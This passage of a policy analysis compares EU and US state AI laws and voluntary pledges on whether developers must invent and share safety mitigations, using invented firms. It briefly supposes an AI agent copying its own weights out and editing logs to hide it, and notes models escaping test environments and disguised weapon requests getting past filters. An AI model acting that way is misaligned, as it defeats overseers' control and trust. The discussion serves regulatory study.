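The Code has some protection against this. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must describe and justify its criteria and add a safety margin for errors, such as tests that miss part of what the model can do. For the main risks, such as chemical weapons and loss of control, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must set these limits beforehand, so they can't relax them just before a launch. This helps less if a company's limits were lenient from the start, and signatories may also update their frameworks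 as long as they record how and why.

Other industries don't let the company choose its own risk limit. In aviation, AI Frontiers notes, the US regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. The AI Office could tell Birch that one attack in five years isn't an appropriate limit, and on those numbers it would surely win. It would have a harder time if Birch had written "moderate" and argued that moderate risk was acceptable. The weakest point in the whole argument seems to be that the company writes the limit that triggers the implied duty to invent, and the duty is only as strict as that limit.

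A fourth invented company, Dogwood, avoids the problem by releasing only models that are no more capable than one it already sells. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a signatory can skip outside evaluation and doesn't have to publish a summary of the model report if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer". A model qualifies if the signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the existing model on light, up-to-date benchmarks, and nothing else about it is likely to raise the risk materially. The existing model doesn't need to have gone through the Code's full assessment if it was on the market before the Code came out, the company knows it well, and the company has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

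Dogwood has no duty to invent new mitigations, and it is hard to see why Article 55 should impose one, since Dogwood's own models add little risk. That reasoning doesn't apply if Dogwood uses a much stronger model inside its lab every day.

### Research that the AI Act leaves alone

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6), as reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA, excludes models and systems that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service. The amendments of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left both exemptions unchanged.

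Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads the first exemption narrowly. On this reading, "sole purpose" excludes any model with a second use, so a general-purpose model that also drafts the company's contracts doesn't qualify. The Act doesn't define scientific research but distinguishes it from research aimed at products. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats small-scale work under controlled conditions as scientific and scaling up a production process as product development.

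On this reading, research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault, probably qualifies. So does mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer a model's internal computations. But Pistillo's examples of product research include training methods that patch vulnerabilities in current AI systems, and Cedar's work on its filter looks a lot like that. The exemption would then favor the safety research that is furthest from a usable safeguard. Pistillo concedes that the chemicals analogy is imperfect. CERN's particle collider is plainly scientific but large, and a finding made for purely scientific reasons may end up in the next commercial model.

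Under the exemptions, a developer doesn't have to treat every experiment as a product. A lab can train a deceptive model to study deception without evaluating it for systemic risk or filing a report on it. Other EU law still applies, as do the rules on testing in real-world conditions. Under Recital 25 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), researchers should also follow recognized ethical and professional standards. The usual duties begin once a model that came out of research goes on sale. The exemptions also don't cover models already on the market, so Alder can't refuse to show the AI Office its filter tests just because a research team ran them.

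Article 2(8) exempts research before release from the Act, but the implied duty mostly survives because the Act can still set conditions for selling the result. The exemption does cast some doubt on one part of Measure 4.2, which bars signatories from continuing to *develop* a model with unacceptable risks. Article 55 does mention risks from development, but the AI Office would have a much stronger legal basis for telling Alder not to release a model than for telling it to stop training one.

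Companies also use models that they haven't released. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, as Pistillo notes, and developers increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones. AI Frontiers treats models used only for internal research as outside the Act, and calls this a crucial gap in addressing the risk of losing control of a model. Pistillo considers the question open but finds good arguments that the Act does apply to internal use. It covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, and under recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. In California, SB 53 explicitly requires large frontier developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use.

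Whether the Act covers internal use greatly affects Dogwood's choice between inventing a safeguard and stopping. If internal use is outside the Act, Dogwood can "stop" and still keep most of the benefit of its strongest model. If Pistillo's arguments are right, Measure 4.2 also bars internal use while the risk is unacceptable, and Dogwood has a much better reason to look for a safeguard.

### What the courts may expect

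Injured people can sue, and the prospect of a large judgment may influence a company that isn't afraid of the AI Office. It matters a lot whether the claimant has to prove the company was careless.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards already carry legal weight in the United States, because courts look to customs and standards when they decide how careful a company should have been. Following the custom isn't always enough. In a 1932 case, a court found fault with a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one. The court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

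Kierans and colleagues apply this to the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The framework is voluntary, and a companion document on generative AI suggests that companies plan how they would stop developing or deploying a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many leading developers appear to have no such plan, and Kierans and colleagues conclude that these companies may already be in breach of their duty of care. That conclusion is bold, because NIST tells companies to use the framework as best suits their needs, and a claimant would still have to show that the missing plan led to the harm. It does seem fair to predict that courts will at least read the framework.

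The court expected the tugboat's owner to buy a radio because radios were already on sale, but it did not expect the owner to invent one. By the same logic, Alder could be negligent for keeping a 4 percent filter when a cheap 2 percent filter is available, even if the whole industry still uses 4 percent filters, but it would not be negligent for failing to invent Cedar's filter.

The EU has gone further toward liability without fault. Under its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Software now counts as a product, and under recital 13 the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports. The EU abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so negligence claims remain largely a matter of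 national law.

The directive applies to products that reach the market or go into service after December 8, 2026. A correction of May 7, 2026, changed the date from December 9. As of early December 2026, the directive therefore doesn't cover any AI model. Models released on or before December 8 stay under the 1985 directive unless a later update changes one so much that the law treats it as a new product.

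Article 11 gives manufacturers a defense if they can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so what the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. The proof must cover the whole time the product is under the manufacturer's control, which includes any time the manufacturer can still update the product's software.

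Suppose Alder releases an AI agent in January 2027 with a flaw that no existing test would reveal. In March a university publishes a test that reveals it. In June the agent wipes a customer's family photos, a kind of loss that the directive covers. Alder could have used the defense in February, but by June it probably can't, because the flaw has been discoverable for three months. Alder would then have to compensate the customer, even though no one had ordered it to read the university's paper.

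The defense applies only if the defect couldn't have been discovered, so it fails when everyone knows that a certain trick makes chatbots dangerous, even if nobody knows how to stop it. Alder can then invent a fix, withdraw the product, or keep selling it and pay for the damage. Measure 4.2 doesn't allow that last option. Liability without fault gives a company a reason to invent a fix, which negligence law doesn't do here, although Alder could still argue that its product was never defective. The test is whether the product provides the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Under Article 7, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so Cedar's filter wouldn't by itself make Alder's product defective.

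The directive has no separate version of the defense for AI. The closest it comes is Recital 32, which would keep a manufacturer liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior and that behavior causes harm. A court could use this to reject the argument that nobody could have foreseen what a model would do. But a recital can't override an article, so AI developers can still raise the defense in principle. Member states may remove the defense for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest, so it could cover AI in some countries and not in others.

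Other provisions make it easier to sue AI companies. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such technology, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works.

Still, liability is only a partial substitute for a research duty. Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or private data, so companies have little reason to study risks to elections or public debate. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages adds the least incentive to study the worst risks. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could compensate.

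The defense may even make it slightly risky to look for defects. If Cedar's researchers discover a new way in which AI agents fail and tell nobody, that knowledge is hardly accessible to Alder, so Alder keeps its defense. But Cedar's own agent has the same flaw, and by finding it Cedar has shown that it could be discovered. A court can order Cedar to hand over its research file.

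## What developers must report to regulators and publish

A court can make Cedar open its research file only after somebody sues, but regulators get information much earlier. In the EU, a company must describe its safeguards to the AI Office before it puts a model on the market, and in California it must publish an outline of them. After a serious accident, it has days or weeks to report what happened. These duties make developers disclose more about safety than any other binding duties do, so if the law requires anyone to share a reusable method, that requirement should be among them.

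### The model report

Under Commitment 7 of the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office a model report before releasing a new model in the EU. Under Measure 7.3, the report describes every safety mitigation the signatory has put in place, how each one meets the Code's standard for safeguards, and its limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behavior may make later instances of that behavior harder to spot.

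The report also compares the model's risk under its current safeguards with its risk when testers draw out everything it can do. It includes the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can form their own view. It outlines the new mitigations the company plans for the versions it will develop over the next six months.

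Cedar's report would have to mention the weapon filter, the 0.4 percent of test requests it misses, and any known weakness, such as a higher failure rate in Finnish. It is less clear whether Cedar would have to explain how it built the filter. A "description" could be one paragraph or detailed instructions for building the filter, and recital (c) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* says only that the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk. However, an official would need to know what Cedar trained the filter on to judge whether it would still work next year, and could ask. The AI Office could therefore end up with a method that other companies could reuse.

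Under Measure 7.5, signatories report changes in the wider risk landscape. These include scaling laws that suggest new ways of making models more capable, new architectures that are much more efficient, and techniques that make it easier to spread training across many sites. Signatories also report anything that affects how well mitigations work. The Code's example is a model whose chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, has become harder for people to read. Developers can watch those notes for signs of misbehavior. If Cedar found that a cheaper way of training made the notes unreadable, the AI Office would learn that this safeguard may stop working at every company that adopts the method, but not how to fix it.

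The AI Office can therefore compare Alder's leaky filter with Cedar's good one, and could tell Alder that missing 4 percent is no longer appropriate. It would have much more trouble telling Alder what Cedar did differently.

### What the AI Office may pass on

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code, as well as investigations and public security. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

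Article 78 makes an exception that lets authorities exchange information with each other and issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore tell developers that a new disguise is getting past weapon filters. The article has no rule on whether a warning may include the remedy. If the remedy is Cedar's trade secret, the AI Office would probably need Cedar's consent to share it.

Signatories couldn't ignore such a warning. Under Measure 2.1, when they draw up their list of risks, they must take into account relevant information they receive from the AI Office, its panel of independent experts, or other bodies that the AI Office endorses for the purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. But the Code doesn't require anyone to send them this information.

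Developers publish less than they report to regulators. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The summary of a model report gives high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the signatory may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

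It isn't obvious when publishing a summary would be "necessary" to mitigate a risk. Publication may help because outsiders could catch a mistake in the company's reasoning, or because rivals could copy a good safeguard. But rivals can't copy a safeguard from a high-level description, so if that is the purpose, the required summary would be too thin to serve it. The company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. The condition matters less for large frontier developers that also operate in California, because they have to publish a comparable document there anyway.

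### Access for outside evaluators

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, information also gets out through people who don't work for the developer. Once a model is on the market, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators adequate free access to its most capable version, to the chain of thought where there is one, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The version with the fewest safeguards is probably the most valuable for research on mitigation, because an evaluator can run the same weapon requests on both versions and measure how much the safeguards achieve.

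The signatory publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not train on the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, or retaliate against them, legally or technically, for what they test or publish. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can delay publication for at most 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings, unless exceptional circumstances require longer, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

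Suppose a university team finds a way to disguise weapon requests that gets 300 out of 1,000 past Alder's filter, and tells Alder on Monday, May 3, 2027. Ignoring public holidays, Alder can delay the paper until June 14. After that, the team may publish, and every other developer can test its own filter against the disguise. But if Alder hasn't repaired its filter by then, it will surely invoke the exception that allows a longer delay, because publishing a working method for getting help with nerve agents would clearly increase risk. The Code doesn't limit how long that delay can last.

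This is the best route in the EU rules for getting new safety knowledge to competitors. Most of that knowledge will be about how safeguards fail, but a paper that explains why a filter fails often helps explain how to fix it. The route's effect depends heavily on how "adequate" is interpreted. A company that admitted only two friendly professors as evaluators would claim to have met the measure, and the AI Office would have to show that two were too few. The measure also doesn't require evaluators to publish anything.

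The American state laws have no counterpart. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties, but a short description might be enough. The law's definition of deployment makes outside evaluation a little easier, because it excludes giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation. A company can therefore give evaluators early access without first publishing its transparency report.

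### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Measure 9.3 of the Code turns this into a number of days, which in general run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
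| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to people's health or basic rights, to the environment or to property | 15 days |

Under Measure 9.2, the first incident report gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence of its involvement. It also covers what the company has done or plans to do, and what it recommends the authorities do. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident ends, and by then the company must include its analysis of the root cause, with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm.

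A root-cause analysis contains much of what another developer would want to know. If Birch explained to the AI Office how its user got past the filter and what Birch changed afterward, a competent engineer at Alder could learn a lot from the file. The EU's final report comes closer to describing a method than any other incident report the four regimes require. But it arrives late, covers a single failure, and stays confidential under Article 78.

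These deadlines apply only to serious incidents, and what counts as one is disputed. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI reasonably called this definition the weak point of the duty. Article 55 covers models, which are only one part of a system, so a developer can argue that the fault lay in software that somebody else built around the model. It can also dispute how indirect a cause may be, for example whether a model led to harm if it wrote a convincing lie, a user posted it, and a reader then stopped taking their medicine.

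The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives companies five days to report stolen model weights, though theft isn't among the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. A developer could argue that a code can't add to the Act, so a theft counts only once it has led to one of the listed harms. The AI Office could reply that recital (i) of the Code has signatories interpret every measure in light of its aim, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. For signatories, the AI Office's reading seems better, because death and injury have their own deadlines, and a separate deadline for theft would be nearly pointless if the clock didn't start until someone was hurt. A company that hasn't signed the Code has a stronger case, because it is bound only by the Act.

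The Code tries to make companies less reluctant to report by stating in recital (j) that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The recital also explains that companies should keep records before anything goes wrong because information about what led up to an incident may already be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice it.

### Three state laws from one template

California's law came first, and large parts of the New York and Illinois laws repeat it word for word. In all three states, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering the same ten topics. These include the capability thresholds that signal a catastrophic risk, the risks of using its models internally, and how the company mitigates risks, secures unreleased model weights and responds to incidents.

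One difference in wording could matter. In California and Illinois, a company must describe how it "approaches" each topic. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. To meet California's requirement, Cedar might write that it uses classifiers to block dangerous requests. For New York, it might also have to explain what the classifiers detect, how often it retests them and what happens when one fails. A rival would learn more from that, but not enough to build the filter. Since a company can publish one framework for all three states, New York's standard may become the one all companies follow in practice.

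A large developer also publishes a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took to follow its framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, requires these summaries to be machine-readable, which would make it easier for researchers to compare companies.

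The laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe that one occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
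| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| First annual state report | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

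If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws also require the company to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York's original act set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendments cut both to a tenth of that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. For a company with $500 million in revenue, just below the threshold for the main duties, a $1 million penalty would be 0.2 percent of revenue. The EU's 3 percent fine would cost the same company $15 million, and the EU Act's alternative maximum of €15 million could make the fine slightly higher.

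The summaries about internal use also give the states some facts about models, in this case models that nobody outside the company can use. These summaries are confidential. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the state's business law on these duties, restricts access to authorized staff and exempts the summaries from public records requests.

New York and Illinois allow the same redactions as SB 53, and all three states require companies to keep the unredacted text for five years. None of the three laws requires companies to routinely send that text to the state, whereas a signatory of the EU Code gives the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. SB 53 gives California officials no standing right to see what Cedar redacted from its framework.

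From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will be able to see a company's unredacted documents. The auditor will also assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements in how it ensures compliance. The company must then publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. Other developers could learn from these reports how to make sure nobody skips a safety test. They are less likely to learn about technical safeguards, because the auditor checks procedures. New York lawmakers originally passed a similar requirement but dropped it in negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

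The one provision in SB 53 meant to produce new knowledge applies to the state rather than to developers. It requires a consortium to plan CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster to support research, and to report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. The provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Stolen weights under four laws

On Wednesday, March 3, 2027, Alder's security team discovers that thieves have copied the weights of its best model. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, so the thieves can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. On Tuesday, April 6, the police tell Alder that the thieves have used the model to take over the controls of a chemical plant, and that a worker has severe burns. Alder has signed the EU Code and is a large frontier developer under all three state laws.

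| | After the theft (March 3) | After news of the injury (April 6) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | First report by March 8, then updates at least every four weeks | Serious harm to health: report by April 21 |
| California | No report | Report by April 21 |
| New York | No report | Report by April 9 |
| Illinois | No report | Report by April 9 |

For almost five weeks, Alder has to report the theft only to the AI Office. All three states treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". An employee might still tell California, since SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Alder also can't tell the public in March that its weights are secure, because the states forbid materially false statements about how a developer manages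 catastrophic risk.

Several reporting deadlines run from April 6. If the thieves still control the plant and could kill someone, Alder must alert the police or another suitable authority by April 7. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by April 9. Alder has probably just sent the EU an update, which was due by April 5 if it filed its first report on March 8. If the police recover every copy of the weights on June 4 and that ends the incident, the final EU report is due by August 3.

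Suppose the thieves got in through the account of a contractor who maintains Alder's servers, and Cedar uses the same contractor. Cedar needs to know this in March. The EU's first report must cover the chain of events, so the AI Office may well know about the contractor by March 8. It could warn Cedar, but the Code doesn't require it to. The state laws require only a short, plain statement of what happened, which could leave out the contractor. California may forward the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and New York may forward it to other government bodies. Neither law mentions forwarding it to other developers.

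Cedar might read about the theft in the annual reports due from California and New York in January 2028, or in the Illinois report due a year later. By January 2028, the thieves will have had ten months to try the same account at Cedar. The reports also give anonymized totals and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity.

Alder may also owe a penalty. If it promised in its framework that no contractor account could access the weights, the theft shows that it didn't follow the framework, and California can seek up to $1 million. The penalty gives Alder a reason to improve its security, but perhaps also to disclose as little as possible about how the thieves got in.

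### Near misses

If an alarm had locked the thieves out before they reached the weights, Alder would probably not have had to report the incident under any of the four regimes. But the contractor's account would have been just as dangerous to Cedar, and the incident would have been more instructive because a safeguard had worked.

Under Measure 1.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory may have to reassess its framework before the usual yearly review if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. The measure covers near misses involving "similar models" as well as the signatory's own. Signatories must also consider near misses when they list their risks. Cedar should therefore respond to Alder's near miss if it hears about it, but it might not, because Alder has no duty to tell anyone. The AI Office may learn of near misses only later,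 when a company reports an actual incident and includes patterns it noticed beforehand.

The states require reports of one kind of event in which nobody gets hurt. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, that counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose an AI agent inside Dogwood copies its own weights to an outside server and edits the logs to hide this. Dogwood would have to report it within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. If the agent did the same in a test designed to provoke deception, Dogwood wouldn't have to report it. This makes sense, because otherwise companies that tested hard would file reports every week. But the most informative cases of deception may well come from such tests, and the states learn the results only to the extent that the company includes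 them in its summaries.

### Safeguards that worked

Incident reports are a poor way to find out which safeguards are good. On the figures used earlier, Alder's filter leads to an estimated 0.16 nerve agent attacks a year and Cedar's to 0.016. Over six years, the expected number of attacks is about one for Alder and a tenth of one for Cedar. If attacks occur independently, there is a 38 percent chance that Alder will have none to report, and Cedar probably won't either. A regulator who sees only incident reports could easily conclude that the two filters are equally good, although Alder's misses ten times as many requests. Incident reports are even less informative in California, because a model's help with a weapon probably counts as a critical safety incident only if the attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

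A safeguard that works therefore has to appear in the other documents. In the EU, Cedar lists its filter in the model report along with the test results, and the AI Office can see that the results are unusually good. In the states, Cedar summarizes its tests and the "other steps" it took to follow its framework. If Cedar publishes numbers, a careful reader at Alder might notice that they are ten times better than Alder's and wonder how Cedar achieved them. Alder would then know that a better filter is possible, which may persuade its managers to fund a search for one.

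Officials in New York and Illinois may include in their annual reports any information they consider relevant to frontier model safety, while California's annual report covers only incidents. A New York official could therefore describe the safeguards that seem to work best, as long as the report revealed no trade secrets. But the official would have to rely largely on what companies had already published, because the confidential reports New York receives are about incidents and internal use.

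### SB 53's first year

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, but outsiders have little way to tell whether developers report what they should. California exempted incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from its public records law, and the first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a framework and transparency reports on its website, but the law doesn't give outsiders the access they would need to check whether those documents are accurate.

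*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, is the most substantial study so far, though it is more a guide to implementing SB 53 than an audit of compliance. It presents the law as a response to a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad policy if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. The law is meant to help by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. One remaining task the study lists is making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Three people who wrote or advised on the study have since joined organizations with a direct interest in the law: the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

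The study's examples suggest why information may be lacking. To show that once hypothetical risks are now real, Ziosi points to models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Under SB 53, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own counts as a catastrophic risk only if it exceeds the law's high threshold for casualties or damage. The company therefore did not have to report such a break-in unless it caused enormous harm, or the model dangerously deceived its developer or injured someone while out of control. The definition leaves out many events that other developers could learn from before anyone is hurt.

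John Bailey argues in a report for AEI that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to keep filter designs out of statutes, but a weaker one for keeping the threshold for incident reports so high, since a lower threshold would require companies to report more without telling them how to build their systems.

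Moses (2026) is less sympathetic in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Moses complains that developers write most of the required disclosures themselves, and that their risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information. The post cites no cases, so it is better evidence of what critics believe than of how often reports have these flaws.

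Governor Newsom seems to share some of the worry. In September 2026, Moses recounts, he ordered state agencies to recommend by November 16 how California might expand incident reporting and require independent verification. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that within days of that deadline the state announced proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the labs. A monitor at Cedar could see the filter at work and read the research behind it, but could tell Alder only if the monitor's confidentiality terms allowed it.

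There is even less evidence that regulators pass lessons on to other developers than there is about compliance. In its findings, the legislature hoped that better evidence would help policymakers "recognize leading safety practices". But the law gives no agency the job of identifying those practices or telling companies about them, and the annual summary goes to the legislature and the governor.

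## Voluntary commitments and exchanges between developers

No AI law in force in the EU or the United States requires a developer to give a mitigation method to a competitor, and the rules in China, South Korea and Japan don't appear to either. The EU came closest in March 2025, with the sharing measure that was later removed from the Code. Whether Alder gets Cedar's filter therefore depends on what Cedar is willing to promise. Developers have signed many voluntary commitments since 2023, and six of the largest also run a private exchange.

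### Five sets of promises

The White House collected the first set of voluntary commitments on July 21, 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Benton Institute, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*). Eight more companies joined that September (White House fact sheet, 2023), and Apple followed in 2024. Governments and industry groups then collected four more sets.

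| | Who made the promise | Research | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, mostly American | Prioritize research on societal risks | Work toward sharing information on risks and on attempts to get around safeguards |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | No list of signatories; 20 organizations reported on it in the first round | Prioritize research that reduces risks | Encouragement to share research and best practices on mitigation |
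| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Keep making mitigations more effective | Publish how they comply, except where this would raise risk or reveal too much commercial information |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | 17 companies at first, including DeepSeek | Carry out safety research | Be more transparent about models |
| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Frontier developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam | Study how people use AI; test models in more languages | Produce evidence for policymakers |

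The G7 code comes closest to calling for what Alder needs, because it mentions research on mitigation and encourages organizations to share it. The White House text calls for information about dangers, such as a new way to get around a filter, but not about how to fix them.

The New Delhi commitments, made at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, have the least to do with mitigation. Companies agreed to "generate evidence that supports policymaking", as quoted in the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* adds that the evidence should support policy on issues including jobs, and that the companies also promised multilingual evaluations. A test in Hindi could usefully show that a weapon filter lets more through in Hindi, but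 someone would still have to fix the filter. Brookings (2026) saw the summit as shifting the global agenda from safety toward the spread and adoption of AI.

A promise to "work toward" something is hard to break. A developer that keeps its filter secret for ten years but attends a yearly workshop on chatbot safety can say that it is still working toward sharing. A promise to "prioritize" research is nearly as loose, because the texts don't say what the research has to rank above. Where the texts only encourage developers to do something, developers have made no commitment that they could break.

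The Seoul commitments are easier to test because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and anyone can look for the document. Mistral signed but got an F for safety frameworks in the *AI Safety Index*, a report card that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026.

Signatories in Seoul also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. This is a voluntary version of the "invent or stop" condition in the EU Code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all signed in Seoul, but the index's reviewers found that all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that no longer expects to stop has less reason to look for a missing safeguard. The EU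 Code's stop condition still applies to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but Meta hasn't signed the Code.

Outsiders do most of the checking on whether developers keep their voluntary commitments. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, was still emailing signatories of the White House commitments to ask what they had done to meet them. It gave them until mid-January to send a statement. No government agency had a record of the companies' actions that the center could request instead.

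The G7 code has a somewhat better reporting system. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched a standard questionnaire about how companies apply the code, and it published the first answers in April. One section covers research and investment in safety. The standard questions make companies easier to compare, but the companies write their own answers, and the OECD's analysis of the first 20 submissions summarizes those answers without auditing them. Cedar could complete the research section by listing its papers and university partnerships, and it wouldn't have to attach a filter.

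### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's wording on hacking with recent incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

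Each company is to set up four layers of control: safeguards and monitoring for its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). They could use those meetings to exchange safeguards, but the accord doesn't require them to.

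A company that never hired an auditor would clearly breach the accord, but one that hired an auditor and ignored the findings would be much harder to catch, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Neither would be fined. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but told reporters that it was only "a start".

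Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's September article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They are modeling it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support in the administration. They haven't said what the body could do to a member that ignored its standards, and sharing safeguards isn't among its reported tasks.

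On December 4, 2026, the Ditchley Foundation announced the newest promise, a set of ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The principles create no law and carry no penalties. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests they are useful in practice because people could later quote them back at the companies.

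### How the Frontier Model Forum's exchange works

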